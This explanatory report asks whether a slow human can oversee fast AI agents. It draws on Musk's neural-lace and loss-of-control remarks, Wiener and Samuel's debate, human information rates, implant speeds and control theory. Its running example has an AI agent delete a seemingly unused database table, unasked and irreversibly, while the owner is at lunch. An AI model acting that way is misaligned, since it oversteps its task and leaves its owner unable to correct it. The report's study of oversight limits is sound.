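# Can a slow, low-bandwidth human keep directing a much faster artificial cognitive layer?

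## What does it mean for a slow person to direct a fast machine?

People mostly direct AI systems by telling them what to do in ordinary language and then looking at the result. Suppose the owner of an online shop types "find out why the checkout page is slow and fix it" into an AI system that can read files, run programs and change code, then goes to lunch. Over the next forty minutes the system takes several hundred steps. It reads logs, tests a guess and drops it, rewrites a database query, deletes a table that looks unused, and runs the tests again. The owner comes back to a half-page summary and a faster checkout page. She gave the order, and she can undo some of the work if she dislikes it. It is harder to say whether she directed the steps in between, and it would be just as hard if she used a brain implant instead of a keyboard.

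### Terms

Economists call a party that works on another's behalf the agent, and the party it works for the principal. Here the principal is the shop owner, and the agent is an AI system that does the work and chooses how. This report also calls that system the fast layer, because it thinks and acts in the time between one human instruction and the next. The term applies whether or not the system is connected to a brain.

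Throughput is the number of bits a party can take in or send per second, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Latency is the delay between an event and the controller's response to it. A setpoint is the target value that a controller gives to a lower process, which then works to reach it. For example, a householder gives a thermostat a setpoint by turning it to 20 degrees, and the thermostat then switches the boiler on and off all night while the householder sleeps.

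The shop owner is behind the machine in speed, throughput and memory, and people tend to call all three slowness. Speed is the time a party needs for one step of thought or action, and it adds to latency. Throughput limits how much she could follow even if she watched the whole time, because she cannot read as fast as the system reads and writes. Memory is what each party retains afterwards. The system's log may hold every step, while she will remember the summary or part of it. Fixing one of these gaps can leave the others unchanged. Pausing the machine every ten steps would give her time to respond but would not reduce how much she has to read, and a complete log would help her only if she read it.

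Directing also covers several acts. A person can set the goal before the work starts, at their own pace, and it may take only a few words. Correcting the course is more demanding, because the person has to know where the work is heading and respond in time to change it. Stopping the machine requires sending only one bit, but the person must know when to send it. The owner set the goal. She could not have corrected the course from a restaurant, and she could have stopped the deletion of the table only if she had known about it beforehand. So a forecast that humans will or will not "stay in control" of AI means little unless it is clear which of these acts the forecaster has in mind.

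### Musk's third layer

The best-known proposal for closing the gap comes from Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink. *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (Furness, 2016) reported an early sketch of it from that year's Code Conference. Musk described a brain with a limbic system (deep structures tied to emotion and drives), a cortex (the folded outer sheet that does much of the reasoning and planning), and above them a digital layer that would work with the other two as the cortex works with the limbic system. He named output as the obstacle, since people take in a great deal through their eyes and ears but send out very little through their fingers and voices.

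In 2018 Elon Musk said that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system", although people may think their reasoning part is in charge (organism.earth, *Elon Musk*). In an interview that year, he also said that phones, computers and watches already form a "digital tertiary layer" (Axios, *Elon Musk*). On that view, people already have the third layer, and an implant would improve their connection to it. By 2019 he was describing a layer "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" that would coexist peacefully with the rest (Brown, *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. ‘superintelligence’ to the brain*). Brown also quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who called the plan "nonsense" and wanted attention to go to unjust automated decisions and autonomous weapons instead.

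The fullest version appears in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024. Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, and Musk suggested that they might be a "source of will". By his account, the limbic system produces the desires for food and sex, and the much smarter cortex spends a massive amount of its effort satisfying them. Phones and laptops already add computing power to that effort, and he gave dating apps as an example. In what he called a benign scenario, a far smarter AI might likewise keep trying to make the human limbic system happy. In the vocabulary above, the limbic system supplies the setpoint, and the cortex, the devices and the AI track it.

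If Musk is right about the brain, which a later section examines, his analogy shows that a cleverer process can serve a simpler one, but it doesn't explain why it would. The cortex and limbic system grow in one body from the same genes, and neither outlives the other, whereas a person and a data centre have no such connection.

In place of that tie, Musk offers bandwidth, meaning throughput. He explained his reasoning to Tim Urban in 2017 for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He argued that someone typing with two thumbs sends out so little that an AI will go ahead alone rather than wait, because the person is "too slow to talk to". In his view, the more the AI works alone, the more separate it becomes, and that separateness makes it likelier to turn on people. With a wide enough channel, Musk thought, the AI would stop being separate and would feel like part of the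 person. By 2024 he was putting human output at under one bit per second, averaged over a day, against an AI's terabits, and he told Fridman that for the AI, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree".

That chain joins a claim about work to a claim about motives. The claim about work is plausible. In the example of the shop owner's lunch, a system that would otherwise sit idle does more between instructions. The claim about motives needs an argument that Musk does not supply. An AI with a well-chosen goal could keep pursuing it for a week without human input, and an AI with a bad goal could pursue it despite a high-bandwidth connection to a human. That connection could also let the AI influence the human. Urban's essay warns that a hacker could use a brain interface to change someone's vote without the person noticing, and an AI connected to the interface would have the same opportunity.

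Urban also objected that even a whole-brain interface would leave a vast difference in thinking speed between the person and the machine. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but defended it as "directionally correct". Such an implant increases the rate at which a person can exchange information with a machine without making the person think faster.

He also conceded to Fridman that having to squeeze a thought into a few words perhaps forces people to work out what is essential in it. He may have made too little of this point. If it is right, a narrow channel could be good enough for setting a goal and still be far too narrow for correcting the machine as it works.

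By 2026 Musk no longer expected humans to keep control. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February he said it would be "foolish to assume" that anyone could maintain control over silicon intelligence a million times greater than biological intelligence. He thought people could still try to give the AI the right values. For his company xAI, that meant a mission of understanding the universe. His theory was that a curious AI would find humanity more interesting than rocks and want to see how it develops. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that physicists under the Nazis and the Soviets had been rigorous about physics, but this hadn't made them safe to empower. Musk answered that people stuck in a system do their physics within it, and he acknowledged that his hopes for xAI's model were "only probabilities".

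Musk was no more hopeful later in the year. In July, in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he told The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and compared humans staying in control to chimpanzees being in charge. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that he hoped the AI would be "nice to us", according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi* reports that he added in the same conversation that not even the rich would control AI, because it would control itself.

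The chimpanzee and limbic system comparisons both set something simple against something much cleverer, but the limbic system gets its way and the chimpanzees do not. By Musk's earlier reasoning, this is because the chimpanzees have no connection to the cleverer side. In his 2026 statements, humans still direct the machine by choosing its values beforehand, but he has more or less dropped the idea of their correcting or stopping it.

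### Wiener's argument from time

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, reached a similar conclusion more than sixty years earlier by thinking about time, whereas Musk thinks about intelligence. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that machines can produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore interfere with their operation at any moment. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that compared the games it had won with the games it had lost and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

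Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But he argued that even a machine no more intelligent than its operator could finish a task before the operator understood how it was doing it, and any criticism would then come too late to matter. He compared the operator to a driver who sees the danger and reacts, but too late to keep the car from hitting the wall. He wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, but doubted that it would.

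An off switch is useful only if the operator learns in time that the machine should be stopped. Human action is feedback action, Wiener wrote, and depends on information about how things stand. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the brain gets no signals about the body's position. An operator who has an off switch but no timely information is in much the same condition. In Wiener's industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

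The bottle factory is the most useful of his examples because nothing in it is especially fast. The factory makes bottles at an ordinary industrial pace, but the owner is ruined because losses pile up before he learns of them. The quantity to watch is therefore latency relative to the rate at which harm accumulates, and a machine can cause this kind of failure without being superhuman at anything.

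Wiener concluded that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they cannot get the data to intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. He also warned that a machine trained on war games might achieve a victory on points at the cost of the country it was meant to defend.

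Wiener's conclusion depends on the machine's action being both "fast and irrevocable." The shop owner can restore her old database query in a minute, but she can't recover the deleted table unless someone kept a copy. Wiener's argument is therefore weaker wherever people can stage the work, pause it or undo it. Where they can't, his remedy is hard to follow, because people often find out what they wanted by seeing what they got.

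Wiener then wrote that the same kind of trouble arises whenever two "control operators" on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. In his example, the human is the faster one. A scientist inside the development of science, where fifty years are like a day in one person's life, can see only a small part of the process and can only partly judge whether it serves human ends. If Wiener is right, the difficulty comes from the mismatch in speed rather than from computers as such, so evidence from nerves, genes and firms also bears on it.

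The same paper makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on speed. Wiener observed that slaveholders want a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. A clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. The Roman still gave the orders, but the Greek presumably had much influence over them. Musk likewise pictures the cortex as a brilliant servant to a simple master, the limbic system, and Wiener expected such a servant to dominate.

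### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply, which says that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, malfunctions aside, puts out nothing that has not been put in. The intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise believes either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

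This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will come to want power, but a much weaker one to the argument from time, which doesn't depend on the machine wanting anything. The magic in Wiener's tales does harm by carrying out requests literally, and his bottle factory has no will. Wiener and Samuel largely agreed that a machine's purposes come from people. Samuel found this reassuring, while Wiener concluded that the machine would carry out a mistaken purpose as fast as any other.

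Samuel does contribute a condition under which a slow person would have little to fear. If every subsidiary goal follows from the one the person gave, getting that top goal right is enough. In 1960 he could point to rules that a programmer had written, which is harder to do now. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Musk contrasted ordinary code, where a programmer can step through to the faulty line, with AI, where an engineer has to work out which stage of training produced a bad thought. He considers the problem harder but solvable.

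Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described the later Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". He also quoted the Wiener of 1952, who saw the dangers of the machine as those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is very nearly Samuel's own position. Two decades without the catastrophe are some evidence for Samuel's view, but they hardly tested Wiener's claims, because few machines had been acting fast and irrevocably on anyone's behalf. By Samuel's account, computers had mainly stored and processed information in that time, and the automatic factory had yet to arrive.

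### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a person who is too slow loses control of the machine. Once the fast layer is far enough ahead, the person cannot follow its work, and corrections come too late. Eventually the person no longer knows enough about the work to set sensible goals. Wiener's argument from time and Musk's 2017 case for bandwidth both support this hypothesis. If it is true, results should get worse as the speed gap widens, even when the instructions are equally good, and anything that narrows the gap should help, whether it is an implant or a machine that waits for the person.

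The rival hypothesis is that slowness is harmless as long as the person sets the goal well and the fast layer tracks it. The sleeping householder is the model for this view, and Samuel's reply and Musk's limbic system analogy also fit it. If the hypothesis is true, failures should trace back to a badly chosen setpoint or poor tracking. Once both are fixed, a thousandfold difference in speed should matter no more than it does between the householder and the thermostat.

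## How wide is the gap, and could a brain implant close it?

A fast typist copying a handwritten page transmits about 10 bits of information per second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found similar rates in nearly every timed human activity they examined, from laboratory tests of the 1950s to video-game tournaments. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more. If they are right, the shop owner's slowness with her AI system comes less from keyboards and screens than from her own brain.

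### Measuring a person in bits

Zheng and Meister ask how many different things a person might do in the next second, and how probable each one is. The harder the action is to predict, the more bits it takes to specify what the person did. They then subtract any variation that doesn't affect the task. For example, a typist who strikes a key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91 probably didn't choose to, and the typed text is the same.

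At 120 words a minute and five characters a word, the typist makes 10 keystrokes a second. A keyboard has enough keys for each stroke to carry about five bits, but English is much easier to guess than that. Anyone who has read "the shop own" can supply the next two letters. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a character of running English carries only about one bit of new information, which gives:

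2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Zheng and Meister tested whether slow fingers limit the typist by looking at a contest in which players study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and solved it in about 7 more. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Studying the cube took him nearly as long as solving it, which suggests that his hands were not the bottleneck. Memory champions also stay within about a factor of two of 10 bits per second. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second, and another memorised 1,467 binary digits at about 5.

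Zheng and Meister list higher rates for some activities: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects in half-second glimpses. Ten is therefore a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. That spread is trivial compared with a factor of a hundred million, but it matters more when considering what an implant could add.

The sensory figure comes mostly from the eye. One cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina discards at least nine tenths of this before the signal enters the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister call the high-volume machinery of sensation and movement the "outer brain", and it handles thousands of things in parallel. Their "inner brain" combines a person's goals and memories with the few bits that matter at that moment to pick the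 next action, and it does only one thing at a time. For example, a guest at a noisy party can follow any one conversation but not two, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one.

Meister explained in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that people can change in an instant which 10 bits get through, as a driver does when glancing from mirror to speedometer. Because people can easily look anywhere, they come to feel that they are seeing everything. Psychologists know this illusion from vision, where people believe the whole scene is sharp because it is sharp wherever they look. Someone with twenty agents' logs open may well have the same illusion about the logs.

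### What the critics would change

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Reviewing an AI system's work is a conscious task, so his objection doesn't raise the rate at which a person can judge a database change.

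The higher estimate for speech, about 40 bits per second from a study of 17 languages, is higher mainly because it leaves in much of the predictability of language. The method used for typing gives only 13 bits per second for speech at a comfortable lecturing pace of 160 words a minute. Even if 40 is the better number, speech has only four times the throughput of typing and is still very slow.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle argues for implants with high data rates. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he founded and runs Paradromics, which makes them. He calculates that just describing a person's posture ten times a second, with 14 groups of joints in 10 possible positions each, takes about 465 bits per second. The typist's method would remove much of that, because an elbow's position now largely predicts its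 position a tenth of a second later. His better argument is that a device may have to record the brain in fine detail even if the message is short, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate of a few characters.

Angle also argues that people want to move and see for themselves, and that a paralysed person may not want a machine to do everything on a one-word command. That is a good reason to build better implants for paralysed people, but he accepts that human behaviour runs at tens of bits per second and thinks more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thought.

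Another reason not to rely too heavily on the number is that it comes from practised people doing tasks with a known right answer. The shop owner might spend ten minutes deciding whether to let the system change her database, and the result is a single yes or no. In bits per second, her judgement is far slower than her typing, and a better keyboard would not speed it up.

### How fast the machine writes

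AI companies measure text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an output speed of 103 tokens per second for Anthropic's leading public model, released in November 2026. According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic also sells a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. The model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, holds a million tokens, or about 750,000 words.

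One instruction can also set many copies of a model to work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives the company's account of an Anthropic engineer who asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. By that account, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop.

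A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 333 tokens a minute, or 5.6 a second. An agent writing 100 tokens a second writes 18 times faster than this person reads, and a thousand such agents together write 18,000 times faster. If the shop owner's system wrote without a break during her forty-minute lunch, she would need twelve hours to read the output. Eight days of uninterrupted writing by a thousand agents would take one person almost 400 years to read, day and night. The real totals are smaller, since agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run. A very good reader, at the top of Zheng and Meister's range, would take in about 12 tokens a second, so one agent would write about 8 times faster than that person reads.

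Splitting attention does not help much. Someone who gave a thousand agents equal shares of an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each, long enough to read about 120 words.

However, the machine can be slow to start answering. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 took nearly four minutes on average to produce the first word of an answer in Artificial Analysis's tests. Once it starts, it writes 103 tokens a second, so a person would need more than an hour to read what it can write in four minutes.

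### Tokens are not bits

By the method used for the typist, 100 tokens of English are about 375 characters and carry about 375 bits, so one agent sends out some 37 times as much information as a fast typist. It does not produce 18,000 times as much information as a person can absorb. The gap is wide, but far smaller than the one Musk described when he compared human speech with terabits, a figure that makes sense for data links between computers but not for anything a person would read.

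Even 375 bits per second is too high, because an agent's log is more predictable than ordinary prose by a stranger. Much of it is text that the reader already has or could have guessed, such as quoted files, standard code, and repeated reports that the same tests have passed. A thousand agents working on one project will also repeat much of each other's material. And under Zheng and Meister's rule, differences count only if they matter to the task. Out of 180,000 words, the shop owner may need to know only that a slow query caused the problem and that the system rewrote the query and deleted a table.

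So the figures of 18 and 18,000 describe a reading gap, which compares the amount of text with the time available to read it. The information gap, meaning what she needs to know and doesn't, could be as small as one sentence, such as "I deleted a table that looked unused." Reading that sentence in a summary would close the gap in two seconds, but a summary that omits it can be clear and still useless for her decision. Somebody has to pick out the sentence, and only the system that wrote the log has processed all of it.

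### What each side remembers

Researchers do not seem to have measured how much people retain of a week's work that they delegated to AI agents, but we can set an upper limit. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. At the same rate, a 40-hour week comes to 180 kilobytes. That rate comes from people straining to memorise for seconds or minutes, so nobody would remember nearly that much of a working week.

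Reading speed sets another limit. A person who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through 600,000 words, or 800,000 tokens. One agent can write that much in less than two and a half hours, and all of it would fit in a single context window of Fable 5.2. By the end of the week, the person would remember some impressions and a few details, and perhaps have a page of notes.

The machine cannot hold everything in context either. An agent writing continuously for a week would produce about 60 million tokens, sixty times what fits in its context window. But the machine has an advantage if it keeps a complete log, because it can then find any line in seconds, even long after the agent that wrote the line has finished.

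In principle the owner has the same advantage, because she can search the log or ask an agent to search it, but she has to know what to ask. She will ask what happened to the table only if she remembers it existed or if something breaks. Even perfect records may therefore not help her, and this part of the gap tends to widen with each week of delegated work she hasn't read.

### What implants have achieved

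Musk proposes to solve this with a faster connection between the brain and his third, digital layer. In 2024 he predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. He repeated the prediction in an October 2026 post, quoted in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), writing that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" in a few years.

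The measured rates are much lower. Neuralink tests cursor control with Webgrid, a game in which players hit target squares on a grid. The fan site ElonX describes a 30-by-30 grid in *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* Hitting one target out of 900 conveys just under 10 bits, so a score of 10 bits per second means hitting about one target a second. According to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an able-bodied person using a mouse scores 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Since the game chooses the target, the score measures how fast people can point, not how fast they could choose among 900 squares.

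Speech implants decode the words a person is trying to say. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that one participant had reached 75 words a minute, with errors in 5.8% of words. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out that the company had not described the test or published a full paper.

The evidence from everyday use is better. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute for a third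 approach, which decodes attempted finger movements as typing. For comparison, the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts smartphone typing at 36 words a minute and natural conversation at 160.

The typist's method puts these on one scale, before any deduction for errors or for the words that a language model in the decoder fills in:

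| Means of output | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant (El Español) | 75 | 6 |
| Speech implant in home use (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 5 |
| Smartphone typing | 36 | 3 |
| Finger-typing implant, top speed (Brown University) | 22 | 2 |

One apparent exception is the rate of more than 200 bits per second that Paradromics' *Think Fast* announces for the company's Connexus implant, over 20 times the first results from Neuralink. The implant recorded activity in the auditory cortex of sheep, which responds to sound, and Paradromics (2026) gives average rates of 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second for two animals. This is a good test of how much a device can read out of the outer brain, but the sheep were hearing sounds and did not have to decide anything.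 In September Paradromics (2026) reported that its first human participant had used the implant to speak in words of her own choosing, including on a phone call with her grandchildren.

### Faster output or faster deciding

For people who cannot speak or move, these devices remove a bottleneck. The man Card and colleagues followed went from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he mouthed his words instead of trying to voice them. Presumably he could think of sentences at the higher rate all along, and the effort of producing them was holding him back.

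Zheng and Meister argue that a healthy person has no such reserve. They use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that one's inner life is much richer than anything one can express in real time. In their explanation, a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all, but has them one after another. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he used, and say he "could just use a telephone", whose data rate engineers matched to human speech. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, similarly said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around the limit.

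The prediction is plausible but untested. Zheng and Meister admit that nobody has found the mechanism behind the limit, so it is hard to be sure that engineers can't bypass it. In their survey, people read and speak at up to four times the typist's rate, which leaves room for a modest gain, but a healthy person can already get most of that gain by talking to the computer. Musk would have a strong reply if someone with an implant could sustain 100 bits per second in a task where they had to make the choices themselves.

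Serruya raises a different objection in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*. Bonobos have much the same eyes, ears and hands as people, but differ in what the brain does between input and output, so "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". This is an argument against the idea that more channels make a person cleverer. It is weaker against Musk's proposal, because he wants the cleverness to come from the machine. But the person still has to understand what the machine is proposing, and a better connection may not help with that any more than it would help the bonobo.

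Directing an AI system depends at least as much on taking in information as on giving instructions, and an implant would help least with taking in information. The eye already delivers far more than the inner brain can use, so sending the same material through an implant would not get it processed any faster. The shop owner's original instruction was 49 characters long, which a fast typist could enter in about five seconds. An implant four times as fast would save her almost four seconds, but she would still have twelve hours of reading.

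## How many bits, and how soon, does it take to keep a fast process on course?

A person who cannot read everything a machine writes may still know enough to steer it. A driver can keep a car in its lane without following the thousands of small explosions in the engine every minute, because hardly any of them affect the car's direction. The owner of the online shop, who came back from a forty-minute lunch to twelve hours of reading, would like to know how much of it she can skip. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep a system near a target, puts a lower limit on how much she has to know and an upper limit on how long she can wait to learn it.

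### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and an early theorist of cybernetics, published the oldest of these limits in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By variety he meant the number of different things that can happen to a system, or that a controller can do about them. Suppose the checkout page can break in four ways and the shop owner knows two remedies. In this invented case, the table gives the result of each remedy for each fault:

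| Fault | She restarts the server | She restores last week's code |
|---|---|---|
| Too many visitors | Page works | Page is slow |
| Faulty update | Page is slow | Page works |
| Full disk | Page loses orders | Page goes down |
| Expired security certificate | Page goes down | Page loses orders |

If she diagnoses every fault correctly, she can get a working page in the top two cases. In the other two, her best option is the remedy that loses some orders, since the other takes the page down. Each outcome appears only once in each column, so two remedies can bring at most two faults to the same result. With four faults, she is therefore left with at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2 outcomes.

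The general form of the law uses entropy (H), the standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

Four equally likely faults carry 2 bits of uncertainty. A choice between two remedies can remove at most 1 bit, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome remains. If the person choosing partly guesses, more remains, because the choice reduces uncertainty only to the extent that it depends on the fault.

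The law holds only if, under any one remedy, different faults lead to different results. The table meets this condition, but many real remedies don't. If the owner has a complete copy of the shop from this morning, restoring it gives her a working page whether the trouble was a bad update, a full disk or a deleted table, and she doesn't have to know which. Because one response fixes many faults, she needs far less variety in her responses than the formula implies. Much of the value of being able to undo things comes from this.

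A controller can also block disturbances before they reach the process. Ashby's examples of such passive defences included the tortoise's shell. An AI system that can read a database but not write to it can't delete a table by mistake, so its owner doesn't have to watch for that.

The controller also doesn't have to supply all the variety herself. Ashby compared his law to the conservation of energy. It rules out directly magnifying a controller's capacity, but a controller can use a small capacity to bring in a larger one. The shop owner with two remedies can hire an administrator who knows two hundred, or use an AI system that does. She then needs enough variety to choose well and notice bad work. The law compares a list of faults with a list of remedies but sets no deadline, so a remedy that arrives next week counts the same as one that arrives now.

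### Errors that grow

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum number of bits per second that a controller must receive to keep an unstable system within bounds. In an unstable system, an error grows if nobody corrects it, as when a broom balanced on a fingertip starts to tip. Girish Nair and Robin Evans established one version of the theorem in *Stabilizability of Stochastic Linear Systems with Finite Feedback Data Rates* (2004), and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter established another in *Control Under Communication Constraints* (2004). Both versions cover linear systems, in which an error twice as large grows twice as much.

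If an error doubles every second and the controller knows only that it lies somewhere in a range 8 units wide, then a second later the range is 16 units wide. A one-bit message about which half the error lies in cuts the range back to 8, and the controller can then push the system towards the middle. At one bit per second, the controller can only hold the range at 8 units, and any new disturbance, however small, widens it. A two-bit message about which quarter the error lies in cuts the range from 16 units to 4, half its starting width.

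In general, if an error grows by a factor *a* at each step and the controller gets *R* bits per step, the range of uncertainty changes by a factor of *a* ÷ 2ᴿ. It shrinks only if *R* is greater than log₂ *a*. When several independent errors grow at once, the controller has to divide its bits among them, and the requirement becomes a sum:

R > log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + … + log₂|λₙ|

Each λ is the factor by which one error grows per step. The sum leaves out errors that shrink on their own, since they don't need correcting.

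Zheng and Meister estimated that a person acts on about 10 bits per second. At that rate a person could at best hold just under ten errors that each double every second. A thousand of them would need more than 1,000 bits per second, over a hundred times what the person has. But if the errors double more slowly, the same person can hold many more:

| Each error doubles every | Bits per second needed for each | Errors one person could hold at 10 bits per second | Growth during a forty-minute lunch |
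|---|---|---|---|
| Second | More than 1 | Fewer than 10 | 2²⁴⁰⁰-fold, so something breaks first |
| Minute | More than 1/60 | Fewer than 600 | About a trillionfold |
| Hour | More than 1/3,600 | Fewer than 36,000 | 1.6-fold |
| Day | More than 1/86,400 | Fewer than 864,000 | 1.02-fold |

The difficulty depends on how fast an uncorrected error grows, as in Wiener's bottle factory, so the table does not include the machine's own speed. A faster machine makes the problem worse only to the extent that its mistakes spread faster, and that depends on what the machine is connected to. For example, an agent that writes a wrong formula into a spreadsheet does more harm if forty other spreadsheets copy from it.

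Nobody seems to know how quickly a typical mistake in delegated work doubles, and many mistakes don't double. A misspelt heading doesn't get worse, and the system deleted the table in one step while the owner was at lunch. The theorem is a guide to mistakes that other work builds on, such as a misread requirement early in a project.

The number of agents can also be a misleading guide to how much correction they need. A thousand agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, and if one message to all of them corrects it, it counts as a single error in the theorem's terms. Shared mistakes therefore take fewer bits to correct than separate ones, although they do more damage if nobody notices them.

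These figures are all best cases, because they assume that every bit concerns the error, that the controller knows exactly how the system behaves, and that no message arrives garbled. Anant Sahai and Mitter relaxed the last assumption in 2006 and found that a high enough average bit rate is not sufficient when the channel is noisy. The effect of a misunderstood message grows with time, so the controller must also become more certain of each past message fast enough to keep up with that growth. An owner who skims a log at 10 bits per second will misread some of it, and so gets fewer than 10 useful bits per second.

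### What delay does

An error that doubles every second grows 1,024-fold during a ten-second delay. If it began as a millimetre, it is a metre by the time the first correction arrives. The general rule is

growth before correction = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

and in an exponent a small difference in delay matters a great deal. Cutting the delay from ten seconds to five reduces the growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

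Delay is a separate problem from throughput. A fixed delay doesn't raise the number of bits per second that the theorem requires, because the controller can calculate how much the error will grow in the meantime. But "stable" in the theorem means only that the error stays within some limit, and that limit may be a thousand times what the person can tolerate. If errors double every minute, the shop owner can send enough bits to control hundreds of them, but an error left alone during a forty-minute lunch will be about a trillion times larger when she returns. She could prevent this by eating at her desk, but not by getting a brain implant to send more bits per second.

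How quickly a person responds also depends on the task. A driver can brake about a second after seeing a hazard, while the shop owner might need ten minutes to understand a change to her database. This is a reason to separate stopping from correcting. She can stop the work as soon as something looks wrong, then take her time working out what the problem is.

### A slow loop around a fast one

Engineers routinely put a slow controller in charge of a fast one, an arrangement called cascade control. For example, a tank of chemicals that has to stay at 80 degrees may sit in a jacket heated by steam. The mixture takes many minutes to warm or cool. An outer controller measures the mixture's temperature and sets a target temperature for the jacket, called the setpoint. An inner controller adjusts the steam valve every few seconds to hold the jacket there. If the steam pressure drops, the inner controller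 opens the valve further before the mixture has time to cool, and the outer controller may never detect the change.

The usual rule of thumb for a cascade is that the inner loop should be at least three to five times faster than the outer one. If the two run at similar speeds, the outer controller reacts to changes that the inner one is still handling, and each can keep correcting for the other. Wiener expected trouble whenever two controllers with very different time scales act together, but a cascade depends on that difference, and a faster inner loop is generally better. This is good evidence that a person's slowness is harmless if they set the goal well.

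It depends, however, on the inner loop tracking its setpoint. If the steam valve is already fully open and the mixture is still too cold, many outer controllers will keep increasing their demand for heat. When the steam pressure returns, the accumulated demand drives the tank far past 80 degrees. If the jacket's thermometer reads five degrees low, the inner controller holds the jacket five degrees too hot, while its own measurements show no error.

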